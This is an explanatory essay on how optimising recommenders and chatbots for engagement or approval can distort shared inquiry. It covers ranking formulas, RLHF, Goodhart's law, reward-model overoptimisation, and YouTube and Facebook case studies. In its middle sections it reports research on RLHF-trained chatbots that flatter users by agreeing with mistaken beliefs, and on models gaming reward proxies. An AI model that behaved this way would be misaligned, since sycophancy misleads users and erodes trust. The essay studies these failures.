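# How optimising recommenders and chatbots for engagement and approval can distort collective inquiry

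## Proxy objectives and what they can do to shared inquiry

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or articles a person sees next, and in what order. A chatbot is a program, built on a large language model, that answers whatever a person types. Companies build both with machine learning, which requires a measurable quantity to optimise. When people look something up, they want, roughly, to end up knowing something true and relevant. That is hard to measure, so engineers tune the system to raise something they can measure instead, called a proxy objective.

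For recommenders, the usual proxy is engagement, meaning any user action a platform can log, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. For chatbots, it is often approval, meaning a user's or paid rater's judgment that an answer is good, given as a thumbs-up or a vote between two answers. Both proxies carry real information, since people tend to abandon videos that bore them and mark down answers they can see are wrong. But a click or a thumbs-up usually comes within moments, before anyone has checked anything, so it tracks plausibility (how convincing an answer seems to someone who has not checked it) more closely than accuracy. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) compares this to selling apples on their looks alone, which would fill the shops with attractive but bland fruit. The problem hardly affects jokes and pictures, which people can judge on the spot,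 but it does affect claims of fact.

### How a feed gets its order

A platform first gathers a pool of candidate items. Models trained on past behaviour then estimate how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each item, and the platform adds the estimates up:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and a is an action that the platform counts, such as a like, a reply or a share. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that the user will take action a on seeing the item, and wₐ is the weight that the platform's staff choose for that action. Σ means "add up over all the actions". Items with higher scores go nearer the top.

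The weights strongly affect how posts are ranked. Suppose a reply counts 10 and a like counts 1. A post with a 5% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.6. A post with a 1% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like scores 0.5, so it ranks lower even though the user is four times as likely to like it.

Ordering items by such a sum is called engagement-based ranking, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes it as the main part of the formula on most platforms. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that a company may care about revenue, contented users or even civic health, but these goals don't determine what an algorithm should show one person at one moment, whereas engagement gives feedback on every post. In 2023,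 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its weights, as Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* The renamed company, X (2026), still uses a weighted sum in its released ranking code, though a transformer adapted from the language model Grok now supplies the probabilities.

Platforms pursue engagement as a means to retention, and Cunningham argues that they would give up a good deal of it to keep people coming back. In the experiments he reviews, engagement-ranked feeds typically raise long-run daily use by between 1% and 9% over feeds that run newest first. Yet Facebook also found, in most of its tests, that demoting scraped posts and exaggerated headlines kept more users in the long run, even though such posts drew plenty of engagement. Working formulas therefore add hundreds of adjustments to the basic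 sum, some of them to correct for engagement being an imperfect proxy for retention.

### How approval becomes a training target

A chatbot's developers start by having raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. They use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people prefer by giving each one a score. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that one answer is preferred to the other, so an answer that scores one point higher is expected to be preferred about 73% of the time. The developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also use ordinary users' ratings in this process, as they did for ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

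Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective in its usual form. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) × KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

where x is the prompt and y an answer. The chatbot under training is π, treated as a probability for every possible answer, and π₀ is the model it started from. The term E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward-model score of answers drawn from π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀: take the logarithm of how many times more probable π makes an answer than π₀ did, and average that over π's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the pressure. A large β shrinks the penalty and lets training carry the chatbot further from its starting point.

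Developers include the penalty because they trained the reward model on a limited range of answers, and its scores are less reliable outside that range. The objective has an exact solution, which shows that ideal training would multiply each answer's old probability by e raised to the power β × r(x, y), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. This adds no new answers but shifts probability toward those that score well, so any other features those answers share also become more common.

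Best-of-n selection is another way to use a reward model, and it needs no further training. It draws n answers, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The method is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Why a proxy comes apart from its target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. People more often quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's law does not specify how the measure fails, or whether progress toward the goal merely stops or reverses.

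*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a large error. This happens with any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Extremal Goodhart is worse, because selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may well be better over the range that raters saw, but a reward model that has learned this pattern will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

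Causal Goodhart happens when someone improves a measure without advancing the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. A video site that starts the next clip automatically may increase watch time in much the same way. Adversarial Goodhart happens when other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own aims. The usual example is a story, perhaps a legend, from colonial India, where officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and residents began breeding them. On a platform, publishers and creators are in the breeders' position.

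### Picking the best of 16

Suppose a system writes 16 answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. Answers vary in accuracy, V, and appeal, S, which are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation ρ. The score is V + wS, where w is the weight of appeal relative to accuracy. This weight describes how the proxy responds in practice, and nobody at the company may ever have written it down.

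The variance of the score is 1 + w² + 2wρ. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. How much of that height consists of accuracy depends on the covariance between accuracy and the score, which is 1 + wρ. Divide the covariance by the score's standard deviation, multiply by 1.77, and the result is the expected accuracy of the chosen answer:

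1.77 × (1 + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

| Weight on appeal, w | Correlation, ρ | Rise in score | Accuracy of chosen answer | Appeal of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.95 | +0.79 | +1.58 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 1.58 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 2.85 | −0.22 | +1.53 |

With w = 1 and no correlation, the chosen answer is about 1.25 standard deviations more accurate than average. Selecting on a perfect measure of accuracy would have given 1.77, but the user still does far better than with an answer picked at random. Either doubling the weight on appeal or making the correlation negative leaves a smaller gain. With both changes, accuracy ends about 0.22 below average while the score still rises by 2.85, so staff who watched only the score would count the result as a success.

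The effect has the same sign as 1 + wρ, so selection lowers accuracy exactly when the correlation ρ is negative and w times its size exceeds 1. Since the size of a correlation is at most 1, this can happen only if appeal counts for more than accuracy. The number of candidates changes the size of the effect but not its sign. With 1,000 candidates instead of 16, the loss in the bottom row grows from 0.22 to about 0.40.

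Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that does not assume bell curves, which real answers do not follow. Under best-of-n selection, a trait becomes more common if it is positively associated with reward rank and less common if the association is negative. The measure of association gives more weight to the very top ranks as n grows. They then tested the idea on sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the situation call for correction. For prompts that contained a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others.

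Cunningham uses a small model of headlines to show why accuracy and appeal might be negatively correlated. Honest publishers run the most clickable true headline, while dishonest publishers run the most clickable headline whether or not it is true, so the most clickable headlines in circulation are disproportionately false. He also explains why data on the posts people see can mislead. If a platform already demotes poor content, a post that is both dull and poor reaches no one. Quality and engagement will then look negatively related among the posts people do see, even if they are unrelated in the full pool, so a leaked chart of what users saw cannot settle the value of ρ.

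### Overoptimisation

In the bell-curve example, selecting from more candidates never reverses the effect. If accuracy improves with 16 candidates, it improves further with 1,000. With trained reward models, it turned out that selecting from more candidates can reverse the effect.

Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports early measurements of it, made at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a chatbot against the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's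 score during the optimisation. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

Under best-of-n selection, the gold score followed d(α − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the rate of early gain and b is the rate at which the gain erodes. The score therefore peaks at d = α/(2b), and the whole gain is lost by d = α/b. Under reinforcement learning, the fitted form was d(α − b log d). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted runs with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given d, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

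If the small model's score had been the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score could never have fallen. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) argue that the effect of selecting on a proxy depends on the tails of its error, meaning how common very large errors are. When the errors are normal and independent of the goal, the link between proxy and goal among the top scorers weakens very slowly. Some other distributions produce a weak Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless. When enormous errors are common enough, the law becomes strong and further selection does harm. Under their rule of thumb for bad tails, a proxy that correlates 0.9 with the goal may justify narrowing the candidates to the top 49%, but no further.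 Picking one answer in 16 would require a correlation of about 0.998.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted newer techniques, which train a chatbot directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimisation. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much gain the preference data can support. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developers allow. Letting K go well above log M adds no gain and risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises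 the square root of log M by only about 40%. They liken the process to choosing among random draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, which is close to the case of the 16 answers.

In these experiments the gold model, or GPT-4 as judge, stands in for the rater, so the curves measure how far the optimised system drifts from what the rater would have said, not from the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a further gap, between the labels people give and what they want, for instance when an answer only appears to do what was asked. A bigger reward model and more data bring the proxy closer to the rater, but they do not help when the rater finds a wrong answer convincing.

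### From one answer to many inquirers

Collective inquiry is many people finding things out together by producing, sharing, filtering and weighing evidence. Scientists in a field do it, as do encyclopedia editors and members of the public arguing about a vaccine. Worse answers for individuals need not damage it, because people compare notes and catch one another's mistakes, and it may not improve with better answers if everyone gets the same ones. A proxy objective can distort collective inquiry by changing what evidence people see, what producers choose to make, how confident people become, and how varied their lines of investigation stay. Whether a given system does any of these things, and how much, is a hard empirical question. Narayanan judges that researchers are not close to being able to fully observe and explain the feedback loops between users and algorithms.

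Ranking largely determines what evidence people see, since few scroll to the bottom. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Even a crude ranking with no personalisation can pull attention away from merit. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, points to MusicLab, an experiment in which participants chose among unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that were lucky early on gained further downloads, so identical set-ups produced different hits, and a song's quality, as judged by a control group, was a poor guide to its popularity.

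Content producers notice what spreads and adapt to it. Narayanan cites evidence that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts won more attention. This kind of effect is easy to miss because companies usually rely on A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to random groups of users and compare their behaviour. Both groups draw on the same stock of posts, so if the ranking has changed what people write, it has changed it for everyone in the test.

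A chatbot could in principle say nothing false and still leave a user more confident than the evidence warrants. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, cites experiments by co-author Steve Rathje and others in which sycophantic conversations left people more overconfident and more extreme in their attitudes. When the experimenters separated the effects of validating language and one-sided factual statements, the one-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme, while the validation mainly made the chatbot more enjoyable.

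Variety is the hardest of these to measure. Lerman argues that the range of material and perspectives narrows through a feedback loop, in which people's behaviour supplies the data that algorithms use to choose what people see, and what they see shapes their behaviour. If all members of a group follow the lead that currently looks best, they will settle a question quickly if the lead is good, but if it is bad, nobody may be working on the alternative. Personalisation, which uses a user's history, profile or stored memory to fit output to them, might help by sending people in different directions, but it could also send each of them toward evidence for what they already believe. To tell these effects apart, one would have to know whether people who hold different evidence ever exchange it, which a count of distinct topics or sources would not show.

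## YouTube: recommending by watch time

Until 2012 YouTube, Google's video site, designed its search results and suggestions to produce views. A view began with a click, so a video could gain views with a title or thumbnail that promised more than it delivered. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (YouTube, 2021), Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the recommender, gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a promising thumbnail and gets somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggestion is another fan talking, and the old system counted both views as successes.

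YouTube changed its suggestions in March 2012 and its search ranking that October to favour videos that kept people watching. In a post that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube told creators that more viewing was a sign of happier viewers and would also bring in more revenue. Total viewing time rose, but according to Goodrow, views immediately fell by 20%, and the company accepted the loss.

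Watch time is harder to win by deception than clicks are, because watching a video takes much longer than clicking on it. Creators still tried to game it. Some shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that such tactics might backfire, because it was optimising the length of the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next.

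### Two networks and a weighted regression

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described how Google built the watch-time objective into its software. Scoring every video for every user would take too long, so the system used two stages, each with its own neural network.

The first stage, candidate generation, narrowed YouTube's catalogue to a few hundred videos. A neural network converted a user's past activity, such as watches and searches, into a list of numbers. Each video had a list of the same length, and training adjusted the lists until a user's numbers were close to those of the videos the user went on to watch. The system then selected the videos whose numbers were closest to the user's. This method relied heavily on similarities between users. If people who watched the same tennis videos as a viewer also watched jazz, jazz videos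 could appear among that viewer's candidates.

The second stage ranked the candidates by how long the user would probably watch each one. The ranking network learned from records of videos that users had been shown and had either clicked or ignored. Ordinary logistic regression would use these records to estimate the odds of a click (the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click). The engineers instead weighted each clicked video by the time the user spent watching it and gave each ignored video a weight of 1.

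Suppose that users saw a video N times and clicked on it k times, and that the i-th click led to Tᵢ minutes of viewing. The model then learns

odds = Σ Tᵢ / (N − k)

whereas the average viewing time per showing is Σ Tᵢ / N. The two are almost equal when k is small beside N, which is the usual case, since people ignore most of what a site offers them. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, an online derivation of the method, checks this on simulated data. With one click per thousand showings, the model's estimate matched the true average to about one part in a thousand. With a click on every second showing, the estimate came out at double the true figure.

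Here are three videos that claim to answer the same health question, with invented numbers. Each has had 1,000 showings.

| Video | Clicks | Average minutes watched per click | Odds the model learns | True minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait with no answer in it | 100 | 0.5 | 50 / 900 = 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Accurate, 3 minutes long | 60 | 2.5 | 150 / 940 = 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Misleading, 40 minutes long | 40 | 12 | 480 / 960 = 0.50 | 0.48 |

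Ranking by watch time instead of clicks moves the clickbait from first place to last, which is the improvement YouTube wanted. But the misleading video now ranks first. It scores three times as high as the accurate one, although fewer people clicked on it and those who did watched less than a third of it on average. Even if every viewer watched the accurate video to the end, it would need about 143 clicks per 1,000 showings to catch up, more than twice what it gets.

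A sound 40-minute lecture would earn the same score as a false one from the same viewing, so the formula does not in itself favour falsehood. As with the 16 answers in the previous section, its effect on accuracy depends on how accuracy correlates with the power to hold attention among the candidates. Under a session-based objective, a short video can make up some of its disadvantage by leading people to watch other videos.

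### Adding satisfaction, then overriding it

Goodrow admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In a January post, YouTube (2019) said that its system already took account of likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent". In April, Fortune (2019) reported that the company was working on a metric called "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work.

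In 2021, Goodrow described a YouTube measure called "valued watchtime". YouTube surveys viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars. Most people don't answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings they would have given, and tests it on real answers held out of its training. The surveys add what viewers say they want (stated preference) to what their behaviour suggests they want (revealed preference).

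The ranking network also changed. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, described a version that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Zhao and colleagues argue that no single behaviour reflects a video's real value to the user, so the system combines the predictions into one score. People click on the top suggestion partly because it is at the top, so the system also corrects for position. Without this correction, the network would learn the effects of its own past rankings as if they were users' tastes.

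None of these signals measures accuracy. Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore overrides its users' responses with the judgements of human evaluators, who assess videos and channels under published guidelines. They consider factors such as the speaker's expertise and whether the content is misleading, and software extends their judgements to the rest of the site. In 2019 the company began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. These include videos promoting conspiracy theories and false cures.

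YouTube first announced a 50% fall in watch time from recommendations of borderline content, and later in 2019 a 70% fall for channels that viewers did not subscribe to. Goodrow gives the 70% figure for the United States, and adds that by 2021 recommendations of such content accounted for well under 1% of consumption. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, noted that nobody had independently checked the 2019 claims against data on what people watched.

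Goodrow also denies that borderline content is especially engaging. He writes that uploads claiming the Earth is flat far outnumber those saying it is round, but get far fewer views on average. This average is weaker evidence than it looks, because a recommender selects the videos likeliest to perform well, and a category with a poor average can still contain some of them. His stronger evidence is that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. At least one correction for quality therefore also improved the company's own proxy.

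YouTube's objective in 2025 and 2026 is less clear. A guide by Tubular Labs, a video-analytics company, lists viewer surveys, likes and shares alongside watch time, much as Goodrow did, but neither source gives the weights. A reasonable guess is that YouTube combines predicted viewing with predicted satisfaction and also demotes some videos, but outsiders cannot tell how much each part counts.

### The charge of radicalisation

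In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube steered viewers towards increasingly extreme videos, from Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants, from videos of Hillary Clinton to left-wing conspiracy theories, and from jogging to ultramarathons. She wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". A month earlier the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that when users showed a political bias, YouTube typically recommended videos that shared it, often with more extreme views. The watch-time objective could explain this pattern, because software that maximises viewing will tend to recommend more extreme videos if they hold people for longer.

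For this to happen on a large scale, the recommendations must become more extreme, people must follow them, and their opinions must change as a result. Early research was mostly about the recommendations. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic Review: YouTube Recommendations and Problematic Content*, noted that most of the studies they reviewed did not account for personalisation. Many started from a chosen video and followed random paths through the recommendations, so they described what YouTube would recommend to a user with no viewing history.

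Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 automated accounts, each of which watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum and then followed the "up next" suggestions. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average video matching the leaning of the most right-wing accounts moved from 0.77 to 0.79 along the trail. For the most left-wing accounts, it moved from −0.75 to −0.79. These shifts were small, but channels on researchers' lists of conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic sources took up a growing share of the suggestions. The share never exceeded 2.5%, though 40% of the most right-wing accounts encountered at least one such suggestion.

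An account that watches only one side's videos does not behave much like a real person, and its results do not show what a person would have watched without the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, recorded on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022, and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations instead. One chose the top sidebar suggestion, another a random sidebar suggestion, and the third a random homepage suggestion.

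The bots that followed YouTube's suggestions ended up with less partisan viewing than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and widened with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist watched. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

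Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the two paths the user's preference. That term is slightly too strong, because the people in the panel had been using YouTube with recommendations on, possibly for years, and earlier suggestions may have helped form the tastes that the bots copied. The experiment does show that, in this period, someone who stopped choosing videos and followed the site's recommendations would usually have drifted toward the middle.

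### Who follows the suggestions, and whether opinions move

Between July and December 2020, Chen and colleagues studied 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them. They used experts' lists to identify 290 extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. They defined a "rabbit hole" by four conditions and counted how many visits met each in turn.

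| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| That channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

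Most viewing of these channels came from a small, committed audience. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and about half of all visits to alternative and extremist videos came from links outside YouTube. Viewers who had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey watched far more than others. But 48% of the suggestions beside an alternative video led to another alternative video. And 3% of participants is not a trivial share on a site with some 250 million American users, especially since Chen and colleagues call their counts a lower bound.

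In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether video recommendations change people's opinions. They built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more. After each video, one group saw three suggestions that shared its slant and one that opposed it, while the other group saw two of each. Participants completed an opinion survey roughly a week before watching the videos and again straight afterwards.

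The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, conservatives in the third experiment shifted by 0.03 in a conservative direction and some of the moderates by 0.05. The other effects on policy opinions were too small to distinguish from zero. The experimenters could reliably have detected shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. In the fourth experiment, they assigned videos instead of letting people choose. A sequence of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than one of constant extremity, but the side the videos took did affect moderates.

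### What these designs can miss

These studies all came after the 2019 changes, and nobody outside YouTube can rerun the 2018 recommender, so Tufekci may have described it correctly. The timing particularly affects Chen and colleagues' data, because a person whom YouTube introduced to an extremist channel in 2017 would appear in 2020 as a loyal subscriber who had sought the channel out. Liu and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they made their suggestions more slanted than YouTube's own.

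These studies also cannot measure slow effects. Participants in the first three of Liu and colleagues' experiments watched for 23 minutes on average, which is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with years of daily use. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots, which have no opinions to change, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Chen and colleagues followed people for a median of 133 days but had no comparison group without recommendations.

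The studies also treat the set of available videos as fixed, so, like A/B tests, they cannot detect changes in what creators make. Creators were adjusting the length of their videos within months of the 2012 change, so some such response is likely. These audits do not measure its size or its effect on quality.

The largest gap for collective inquiry is that measuring how extreme a video is does not show whether it is accurate, since a partisan video can be factually correct and a non-political one can be wrong about vaccines. Even the lists of problematic channels that Haroon and colleagues used include categories such as "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", which describe viewpoints. In Liu and colleagues' fourth experiment, almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, but this does not show whether what they learned was true. Chen and colleagues do cite research from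 after 2019 in which watching misinformation still led to recommendations of similar videos on some topics, though these were a small share of all recommendations. But if the two health videos in the worked example came from channels with no political slant, Hosseinmardi and colleagues' scale would score both near zero, and Chen and colleagues would classify both as "other".

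## Facebook: ranking by meaningful social interactions

The YouTube studies could not show whether creators had changed what they made. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted there, and they blamed a January 2018 update to the News Feed, the stream of posts that users scroll through. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would favour posts from friends and family and posts likely to start conversations, leaving less room for publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching and reading was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

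The company had another reason, which became public in 2021 when journalists obtained internal documents, many of them through the whistleblower Frances Haugen. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that likes, comments and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never fully worked out the cause but suspected that professionally made content, especially video, was part of it.

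### The points

Facebook's staff built the new measure, meaningful social interactions or MSI, in little more than a month. Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* how they chose its weights. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments in which some people's posts received slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting.

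For the first half of 2018, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and an RSVP to an event earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. It counted as significant if it had at least about five words or, for a message or reshare, if it included a photo or video. Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 if the two people only shared a group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. This adjustment followed from the survey, in which people cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many respondents also put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare was worth at least five likes.

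Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook had already begun counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the headline because love, laughter, surprise and sadness reactions earned the same five points as anger.

Suppose a user's friends share two posts, an accurate report and a provocative rumour. The user has a 10% chance of liking the report, a 1% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of resharing it. For the rumour, the chances are 6%, 4% and 3%. All comments are long enough to count as significant, and nobody adds text to a reshare.

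| Post | Likes × 1 | Comments × 30 | Reshares × 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Provocative rumour | 0.06 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 1.41 |

The report would come first if posts were ranked by likes alone. Under the 2018 weights, the rumour scores three times as high as the report, mostly because of its comments. If every action counted 1, the two would score almost the same, at 0.12 and 0.13. A comment explaining that the rumour is false also earns it 30 points, so people who try to correct the rumour help to spread it.

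The multipliers could undo this. If all the activity around the rumour took place between strangers, its score would fall to 0.42, just below the report's. But a leaked document quoted by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio in *Ranking for engagement* indicates that Facebook handled posts by publishers and politicians differently. It scored such a post on the chance that a user would reshare it and set off further interactions among friends, which staff called "downstream MSI", and not on the chance that the user would like it. If both posts came from publishers, the rumour would start with a lead of three to one.

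Facebook revised the weights several times. It cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then, around October 2020, to zero, and it planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. These changes would not affect the order in the example, where the rumour leads without any emoji.

Downstream MSI mattered more. Early tests showed that reducing it for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a stand-in for worthwhile conversation, and now a correction could be rejected for materially lowering it.

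In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. By then Facebook was also trying to show less politics overall. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents the later decline of news on the site.

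### What staff found and what producers said

The 2018 change worked by most of Facebook's own measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but Metz, citing an internal note, reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer produced more visits.

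The effects on quality were mixed. Staff found that posts shared by close friends were more trustworthy than those shared by distant acquaintances, and that users found them more meaningful. But many users surveyed in the summer of 2018 felt that their feeds had got worse. Company researchers also wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Cunningham's warning about comparing only the posts people see applies here, since Facebook was already demoting some poor content. The spring 2020 tests did not depend on such a comparison, because Facebook changed the ranking and found that false content declined.

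In November 2018 a Facebook employee asked in an internal memo whether the platform rewarded outrage. The employee had found that links to BuzzFeed and to 13 other popular publishers and sites drew more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and warned that some publishers would take advantage of this.

Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, had already complained to Facebook in an email that autumn. He pointed to a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that the new ranking also favoured junk science and disturbing news, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial reason to object,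 because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018.

Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the site.

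This is the most direct evidence that a proxy objective changed what producers made, an effect that A/B tests would have missed, but it is testimony. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and campaigners who turned nasty may want to blame an algorithm. However, the testimony came from several countries and from parties with little to gain by admitting that they had gone negative. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. Those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the rise on their own.

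The feed could also have changed even if people wrote the same things. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that the 2018 update changed what users' feeds contained more than the other two large ranking changes it examined, in 2016 and 2021. The 2018 update removed from feeds many non-political posts by Pages (the accounts of publishers, businesses and public figures) that had drawn little engagement. Political posts probably remained because people argue about them.

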